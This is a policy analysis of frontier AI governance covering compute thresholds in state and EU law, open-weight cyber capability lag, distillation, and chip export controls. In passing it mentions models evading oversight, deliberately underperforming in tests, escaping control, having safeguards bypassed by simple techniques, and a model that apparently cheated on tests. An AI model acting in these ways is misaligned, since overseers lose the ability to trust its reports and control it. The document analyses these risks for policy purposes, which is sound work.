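Researchers often combine improvements in algorithms and data into a single yearly rate at which the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* a year, it falls tenfold in 1/log₁₀ *r* years. By then, a capability that first needed 10²⁶ FLOP needs only 10²⁵, and models that have it can fall outside both the EU's presumption and the state laws.

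Three estimates show how much depends on *r*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that Anson Ho and other researchers put it at about 3 in 2024. Their data ended in 2023 and covered only pre-training, so the estimate leaves out the methods that produced GPT-5.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) later put the figure at about 6. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They acknowledge that one number can't fully describe what a model can do, and some companies' models were better at coding or at images than the scale predicted.

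MIRI, a research institute that favours government limits on AI development, published the highest of the three estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper examines the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each capability level with the least compute. The average of the trends, weighted by judgement, was 60× a year, but the median was only 16×. The paper forecasts 20× for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×.

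| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* examines how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. Published estimates of the yearly factor range from 1.1 to 300, including their error bars. Its best guess is 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, so a tenfold fall would take between 7 months and 3.3 years. The estimates are poor because few developers publish their training compute, and because developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally good at real work.

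Some of the gains may also appear only in large training runs. In one set of experiments, a modern design needed 6 times less compute than an older one in small runs, but 26 times less when the runs were 30 times larger. Such gains would help a firm just below the threshold more than a group with a few chips. But the experiments were far smaller than frontier training runs, and nobody knows whether the pattern continues at larger scales.

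Even the threefold rate is fast compared with the pace of legislation. At that rate, a capability that first appeared at 10²⁶ FLOP in January 2027 would need only 10²⁵ FLOP by early 2029, about a year after Illinois's audits begin. A model that could help a novice build a weapon would be just as dangerous if it had been trained with less compute.

### Models that stay inside the company

A threshold may cover a model without requiring anyone to disclose it. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a frontier model, which means giving a third party access for some purpose other than developing or evaluating the model. A company can use a model in its own research for months without having to publish one.

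Before then, large developers' frameworks must still cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of those risks.

But these internal-use duties don't apply to a developer with little revenue. Suppose a company raises billions of dollars from investors, trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and sells nothing. Investment isn't revenue, so unless it has a high-revenue affiliate, the company doesn't have to write a framework or send summaries. It also doesn't have to publish a transparency report while the model stays in-house. Its main remaining duty is to report critical safety incidents, and the public would have little chance of noticing one that the company missed.

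European law is less clear. Ansari cites an analysis that found the AI Act applies, with narrow exceptions, to AI systems used inside a company, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail how the Act's duties would operate when a model runs.

Internal use also takes far less hardware than training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A regulator who watches for large training runs therefore has one good chance to notice the model, during training, before anyone knows what it can do.

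### Large clusters and revised thresholds

Critics disagree about how much of this can happen before a threshold stops being useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Ansari still considers them useful as a first screen, as long as other rules take over once a model is in use.

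The case for keeping them starts with the size of the clusters that large training runs need. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 100,000 chips for 29 days. A government could find a cluster of that size even if the developer did not report it.

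That advantage shrinks as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for the run fell a hundredfold, 1,000 chips could finish it in the same 29 days. At a tenfold reduction each year, compute needs would fall that far in two years. Developers may also learn to spread one run across many small sites, and Barnett points out that untracked chips would make both problems worse. Even when regulators can see a cluster, they can't tell from that alone whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers.

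Governments can also revise the compute threshold. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments to the state's advisers, accepts that compute thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete but argues that regulators in every other field cope with the same problem. Whether they can cope here depends largely on how fast the compute requirement falls. If it falls threefold a year, California's yearly review will happen twice before the requirement has fallen tenfold. If it falls sixtyfold a year, one review could be out of date before the next begins. California's legislature would also have to act on each review, and New York and Illinois would have to change their own laws.

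They would also have to agree on whether to raise or lower the threshold. Much of the current pressure is to raise it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were about to pass the EU's threshold and that experts and governments wanted it updated, but the Commission had not committed to an update. A higher threshold would exempt many harmless models but would also miss more of the dangerous ones that were trained efficiently, while a lower threshold would do the reverse. If equally capable models can differ tenfold in training compute, no single threshold can avoid both problems.

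Maldonado would have CAISI write a definition based on capabilities instead, and the Commission's power to designate models already works partly this way. But regulators would then need tests that reveal dangerous capabilities, so the policy would replace one vulnerable assumption with another.

### Three models that slip through

The next table shows how the portfolio applies to three hypothetical models. A and B are identical, highly capable models trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but A comes from a large, well-known developer and B from a small company that nobody is watching. C was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and is kept for internal use by a company with no revenue.

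| Policy | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| State disclosure laws | Missed | Missed | Incident reports only |
| EU duties | Missed unless designated | Missed unless designated | Unclear |
| Treaty banning training above 10²⁵ FLOP | Allowed | Allowed | Banned, if inspectors find the run |
| Government testing | Tested if the developer agrees | Missed unless the company volunteers | Missed unless the company volunteers |
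| Company framework | Covered | Covered only if the company has one | Covered only if the company has one |

A single efficient training method puts models A and B outside the scope of three state laws, the EU's presumption and the treaty. The Commission could still designate either model, but only if it knew the model existed. It would likely learn of A and quite possibly of B after a public release, when anyone can try the model.

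American testing would probably still reach A, because CAISI, according to CSIS, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements are with specific companies, so they don't depend on how much compute training a model took. Chip export controls don't depend on training compute either.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, foresaw something like model B when he vetoed SB-1047 in 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. The law he signed a year later uses the same 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. An early draft would have required the attorney general to propose a plan if smaller developers became dangerous, but the legislature dropped that provision.

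The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, whatever the size of any one model, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. Such a law would cover A, and it could also cover C if it defined "large" by something other than revenue, such as research spending. But it would miss B, because the law works only if dangerous models come from firms that regulators already know.

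## Slow spread of dangerous capabilities

A law that covers only the largest developers protects people only while nobody else can offer the same dangerous capabilities. Many company safeguards have the same limit because they are deployment gates, rules that take effect when a developer releases a model or gives customers access to it. These rules do little about a customer who can get the capability elsewhere.

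A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can still limit access to dangerous capabilities after release by monitoring use, vetting customers, repairing broken safeguards and, if necessary, withdrawing the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, because they all require control over access to the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one of the few safeguards that remain after publication, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

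Some recent open-weight models offered very little resistance to misuse even before anyone altered them. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's cyber tasks, but it complied after a few repeat attempts. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the 13 attack scenarios that the testing company Irregular gave it, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

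The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that an approach based on nuclear safeguards is no longer enough for weapons of mass destruction. When a model runs on local hardware, nobody can detect its misuse, enforce its guardrails or verify what it is for.

The damage extends beyond the company that publishes, because anyone whom a stricter company turns away can download the published model.

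### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner accepts that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier. But she doubts that governments can keep such AI away from terrorists indefinitely, because the cost of reproducing any fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, falls quickly. Governments can follow the frontier by watching a few enormous computing clusters, but Toner says a task that needs one of those clusters can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

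She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner suggests treating the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability as an adaptation buffer. In that time, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen their defences. The buffer gets longer if wide availability comes later, so Toner supports keeping the newest models private for a while. It also gets longer if people foresee a capability earlier, which is one reason she values trials of whether AI helps novices make biological weapons.

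On this view, dangerous capabilities can become common as long as they spread slowly enough for society to prepare. Toner admits that there may not be enough time. Several threats could arrive within a few years, or essential services could take longer to secure than the buffer allows. A new technique could also make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She limits the argument to misuse by people, and is less hopeful about adapting to models that escape human control.

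Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as more developers can build advanced systems. Any one of them can end the buffer for everyone by publishing its model's weights.

### How far open-weight models lag

AISI measured the lag by finding a closed model that performed about as well as a newer open-weight one, then counting the months between their releases. It used 70 short cyber tasks and gave each model five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

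The lag was longer on simulated network attacks, where GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time. AISI treats these comparisons as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks. It estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

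The US testing centre got similar results for GLM-5.2, finding its cyber capabilities comparable to those of a closed model from February 2026 and its overall capabilities comparable to those of one from December 2025 (CAISI, 2026).

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best models by about three months on average, using an index of general capability that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026, it reported an average lag of four months since January, a capability gap about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cyber skills for GLM-5.3. The research firm Lyptus put the cyber lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

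| Estimate | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 |
| AISI, 2025 tests | Cyber | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Cyber | 5.7 |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Lyptus also found that the length of cyber tasks the best models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The lag is therefore about one doubling, so the best open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

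None of these figures measures how quickly biological capabilities spread. AISI warns that its results cover only cyber and don't support conclusions about other capabilities. It also says the results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Public benchmarks may make open models' lag look shorter than it is. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so Epoch AI's four-month estimate could be closer to eight. But private tests can overstate the gap, because some testers run open models through outside hosting companies that may degrade the models' performance.

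Even eight months is only about half the wait between the passage of Illinois's law and the start of its audits.

### The April 2026 test

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, one should have matched that result between August and November.

An open-weight model completed the attack slightly early. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had completed it in one of ten attempts. Moonshot later published the weights (TechInformed, *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

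But Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than Mythos Preview, which had finished in three of ten attempts. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April and the best American models averaged 28.5 by July. In a separate test of 41 known software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the leading American models did so in 20 cases on average.

An attacker who can keep trying may not need a reliable model. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, seven independent attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52). However, ten attempts are too few to measure that rate well.

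GLM-5.3 is more likely to be a true match. Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Z.ai published the weights after vetted security partners helped evaluate the model.

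In September, researchers at Anthropic wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 is also good at building complete cyberattacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques never worked on Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and had predicted this spread when it withheld Mythos Preview, so outside evidence matters more here.

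That evidence suggests a larger gap. If Lee and Barry's gap of six to seven months is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matched the level that leading models had reached in January or February, shortly before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, a record for an open-weight model. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests.

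The forecast was therefore about right for a first success but probably too early for equal reliability. Closed models had meanwhile improved. By December, GPT-6 Astra was breaking into AISI's harder network every time it completed a run, so the period before open models catch up has started again.

### Distillation and theft

Capabilities can also spread without the first developer publishing anything. Distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) requires only enough access to collect those outputs, so it is possible even when the stronger model's weights are private.

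Recent accusations of distillation are unproven. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment (Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026)). Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. If either claim is true, American developers helped shorten their own lead by selling access to their models.

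The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may pass on some skills better than others. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so answers collected from its models would contain few examples of that skill. This could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but much worse on attacks. If so, a filter on a closed model would slow the spread of the skills it blocks, as well as stopping customers from misusing them. The article offers this only as a possible explanation, and Moonshot may instead have put less effort into cyber skills.

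Theft would remove even that protection, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its capabilities. The stolen model could be unreleased, and the thief would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Defenders might then face attackers with a frontier capability that the defenders didn't know existed.

There is very little public evidence on how often this happens. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said after the November 2026 elections that it seemed "entirely possible" that the Chinese government was stealing weights from American companies, but he gave no evidence. Three of the five proposals in the CSET study assumed that preventing leaks or theft would be effective, but outsiders have little way to check a company's security.

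The effect of a theft also depends on who steals the weights. A government would probably keep them for its own use, which would help one capable state but no novices. If a criminal posted them online, the effect would be the same as if the developer had published them, except that nobody would have prepared the model for release.

### Open models under the law

The three state laws don't prohibit a developer from publishing weights. Under SB 53, publishing a frontier model's weights would count as deploying the model, because it gives other people access, so the developer would have to publish a transparency report at the same time. The developer would also have to report serious incidents, but it may never learn of incidents on other people's computers.

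The laws' strictest duties would probably not apply to Z.ai, the company behind the leading open-weight cyber model. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, far below California's $500 million threshold for a large developer, although investors valued it at about $65 billion in July 2026, according to CAISI. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continued, Z.ai would first pass $500 million in 2028 and count as a large developer in 2029. Even then, California would have to show that the model exceeded the compute threshold and find a way to enforce its law against a Chinese company.

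A voluntary White House framework reviews some closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones yet (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). CAISI does test leading open-weight models, but it finished assessing GLM-5.2 three weeks after the release, when it was too late to change anything.

The Kimi K3 assessment came out four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. It showed that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks, and Moonshot published the weights anyway. The test was informative and arrived in time, but neither testing body could require Moonshot to act on it.

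### How much harm does faster spread do?

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) argues that people have exaggerated the danger. He had earlier written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, with more security incidents but no sudden change in the level of risk. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month and little seemed to have changed.

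A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, which some people called "Black October", followed in late October. Lambert still largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and he takes the heavy workload of security staff as a sign that the system is working. The number of disclosures doesn't show whether he is right, because it counts reported flaws whether or not anyone used them to do harm.

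There is better evidence that an open-weight model adds something to an attacker's existing tools. Software developers often publish a security fix before users receive it in an update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. This was a research demonstration, and a real attacker would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website.

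There is less evidence on biology. If the general lag also applies there, the models anyone could download by early 2026 were roughly as capable as the mid-2025 models used in the laboratory trial of novices. This is only mildly reassuring, because the trial could rule out little.

Test scores may exaggerate what open models can do. Irregular found that code the model had memorised contributed to about 80 percent of GLM-5.3's successful runs in one set of tests for finding software flaws. A model that relies on memorised code may do worse on unfamiliar code. Irregular has seen the same problem in closed models, however, so memorisation doesn't necessarily make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is.

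Cost is a weaker objection. At two bytes each, GLM-5.3's 320 billion parameters take up 640 gigabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer. But people can rent the hardware, and AISI estimated the price of one long simulated attack at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year.

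Open weights also do a lot of good. Users can run a model privately, adapt it, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research, including AISI's own, needs access to weights. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast, so customers now have more choice. But defenders don't always benefit as quickly as attackers. A critic in The Next Web's article notes that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

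Preventing the spread would also take great effort. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* notes that nuclear nonproliferation took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That effort was at least partly enforceable because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, whereas anyone can copy a file of model weights.

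These are good reasons to doubt that every open release of a capable model will be a disaster, and to weigh the benefits before restricting one. They don't make deployment gates more effective, because a gate fails once people can get the capability elsewhere, whether or not they do much harm with it.

### Policies that fail when weights are public

The table assumes that a developer has published a model with a dangerous capability that other companies offer only to approved customers.

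| Policy | Effect of publication |
|---|---|
| Monitoring, account bans, patches and withdrawal | Fail for copies that people run themselves |
| Vetted access | Fails at every company that was restricting the same capability |
| Compute thresholds | Miss people who only run copies, since they train nothing |
| Company frameworks | Can still require tests before release, but can't add safeguards to existing copies |
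| State laws and EU duties | Can still require disclosure before release, but the developer may not hear about later incidents |
| Government testing | Survives, and no longer needs the developer's permission |
| Chip export controls | Still limit how many copies a rival can run |
| Treaty limiting training | Can still prevent more capable models |
| DNA screening and offline backups | Survive, because they work the same way whichever model an attacker uses |

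Publication causes the policies in the first three rows to fail or lose much of their reach together, and the next two lose most of their influence over later events. But publication also makes the portfolio less dependent on developers' cooperation. Testers can study a downloaded model for as long as they like and examine its internal activity, which may help them catch a model that deliberately underperforms. Defenders can use the findings to decide what to prepare for, although the model can't be recalled.

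Chip controls can hold back a government that wants to run thousands of copies of an AI model, but a criminal who needs only one copy can rent enough hardware for the price of a meal.

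## American and allied control of advanced chips

Advanced AI chips are much harder to copy than model weights, and only a few companies can make them. Most of these companies are in the United States or places friendly to it, which gives the US government and its allies some say in who can train and run large models. Chip export controls depend on that influence.

### Who controls each stage

A stage of a supply chain is a chokepoint if so few suppliers control it that they can deny others access to it. Several stages in the production of advanced chips might qualify.

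| Stage | Main suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and AMD (United States) | Huawei, Cambricon and smaller designers sell rival chips |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Chinese plants face limits on foreign equipment |
| Lithography machines, which print the circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | Chinese companies can buy only what Dutch export rules allow |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | No Chinese company makes it in volume |

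American companies lead only in design. TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 chip in Taiwan, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, and two of the three main memory suppliers are South Korean. The US government extends its controls to foreign factories by claiming authority over goods made with American technology.

Allies don't always accept that claim. The Match Act, now before Congress, would give countries such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American limits on chipmaking machines for China. If they refused, the US government would apply its own limits to their machines. Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) quotes the Dutch foreign ministry calling such measures "unacceptable between partners". ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, earned nearly a third of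 its 2025 revenue in China. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, has an obvious interest in protecting those sales, but he may be right that cutting them off would push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster.

### What the controls are meant to do

The main purpose of the controls is to slow China down. They aim to limit the compute that Chinese companies can get for developing and running frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If the most capable models need American chips, their developers are also more likely to be companies subject to American and European law, and the United States would have something to offer China in exchange for a treaty on AI.

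A strategy that relies on a chip chokepoint also depends on the US government keeping the controls in place and enforcing them, on China being unable to replace the missing chips soon, and on a chip shortage limiting what Chinese developers can do. Any one of these conditions could fail even if the others held.

### Licences and shipments of the H200

The United States first restricted AI chips in 2022, then relaxed its policy in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing each application for such sales instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States, a 25 percent tariff and a cap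 on exports to China at half the quantity shipped to American customers.

In November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) revealed that companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and that the US had approved more than 879,000. Over 30 percent of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed firms, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

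Far fewer chips arrived. Nvidia had delivered none by May and very few by July. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, without explaining why.

The main obstacle to H200 shipments was the Chinese government, which was restricting imports to make its companies buy domestic chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, said China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping the chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Anyone judging the American controls by the number of H200s in China would therefore have thought they were much stricter than they were.

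US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips held there have already cleared US controls, and the Chinese government can let them into the mainland whenever it chooses. The H200 has about the same raw computing power as the H100. At the rate assumed earlier for the H100, 600,000 H200s could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about five days, if anyone could connect them all.

Congress may soon make the policy harder to relax. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip bills, including the Match Act, to the annual defence bill. The second, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales to China for at least 18 months of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation ahead of the H200. The third, the Chip Security Act, would have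 the Commerce Department require a way to track exported advanced chips.

The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so the three measures will probably become law. They would still leave the president some discretion. Trump suggested in November that China might be allowed to buy Blackwells after newer chips had overtaken them, perhaps two or three years from now, and an 18-month ban could have expired by then.

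### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. US officials suspected that it was also smuggling chips into China, so they opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

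Government officials disagree about the delay. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months. Prosecutors have not charged anyone, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

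Several AI governance strategies assume that the United States and its allies will keep control of advanced chips. Export controls, compute monitoring and chip-based verification of international agreements all depend on this to some degree. If China obtained enough advanced chips through smuggling, overseas data centres or domestic production, these strategies could weaken at the same time.

Export controls don't need AI developers to cooperate, but much of the enforcement depends on Nvidia, which loses sales when the controls work. Nvidia screens its own customers and holds the sales records that investigators need. It also lobbied for the H200 licences.

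Even the effect of the blacklisting is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argues that it will have almost none, because the department left out a designation that extends a listing to chips made abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and that the listing matters because officials will now refuse Megaspeed a licence by default.

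### Rented chips

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips by renting access to them in other countries, which appeared to be legal. A rule from October 2023 prohibited sending the chips to a third country "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but didn't say whether this covered renting out their computing power. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, as data centres there rented capacity to Chinese customers.

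The rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for chips in any data centre that gives Chinese companies significant computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the rate used above, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. The threshold is therefore low enough to prevent frontier training, though 750 chips could still run many copies of a trained model.

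The bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, while Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in its latest quarter. The forecast suggests that rented chips mattered far more to Chinese developers than licensed ones. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

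It is less clear whether the rule will last. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its export-control rules, and it had supported a bill to give it power over such rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the agency's authority, which could invite a legal challenge. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which WilmerHale interprets as a sign of a split within the government. The AI Overwatch Act also has provisions on remote access, so it could give the restriction a firmer legal basis.

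Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. After that, enforcement depends partly on whether sellers can find out who owns a data centre's customers, since an obvious way to avoid the licence requirement is to use an intermediary with no visible Chinese owner.

### Huawei and the memory shortage

China has replacement chips, but they are scarce. Huawei planned to release its most advanced AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, in the last quarter of 2026. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that the chip's quoted price rose by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000.

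High-bandwidth memory is a large part of the reason. The United States restricted some exports of it to China in December 2024, and Chinese chipmakers increasingly rely on the grey market, where they typically pay several times what other buyers do. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, has reportedly begun trial production of a recent type of high-bandwidth memory. But it lacks the most advanced lithography machines, and Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) finds that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei designs its own high-bandwidth memory but doesn't disclose who manufactures it.

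According to OhmyNews' *화웨이·딥시크가 정의하는 '차세대 데이터센터'*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has announced that it will install 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The US rule scores a chip by multiplying its speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. A 950DT scores about 8,000 and an H200 about 16,000, so DeepSeek's order would equal about 80,000 H200s in raw computing power, less than a seventh of the number waiting in Hong Kong. It could still complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks if the Huawei chips ran as efficiently as H200s.

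They may not, since memory and the links between chips also limit speed. But software can reduce the need for scarce memory. If a model's weights are stored in 8 bits each instead of 16, the chip has to move half as much data, though the model loses some accuracy. The 950 series can also work with 4-bit numbers. DeepSeek designs its models with these limits in mind. The shortage could also ease if CXMT's trial production succeeds, although CXMT would still have to expand well beyond a trial to supply hundreds of thousands of chips.

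### Two readings of strong Chinese models

The best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed models, so critics can fairly ask what four years of export controls have achieved.

Evasion of American export controls may partly explain the success of leading Chinese models. A study described by *The Indian Express* found numerical patterns in these models' weights that suggest their developers trained them on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. If so, the models are not evidence that China can do without American chips. The patterns do not show that anyone smuggled chips, because they can identify the type of chip but not its location, and a developer that rented Blackwells in Malaysia would leave the same patterns.

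Supporters of the controls reply that chip supply limits the scale of Chinese AI, and would limit it more if the US government enforced its rules. Market evidence supports them. Chinese companies are paying several times the normal price for memory, which they wouldn't do if they had enough of it. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, doubled its purchases from the smaller chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX this year to 100,000 chips, and Iluvatar gave up chips meant for its own use to help meet the demand.

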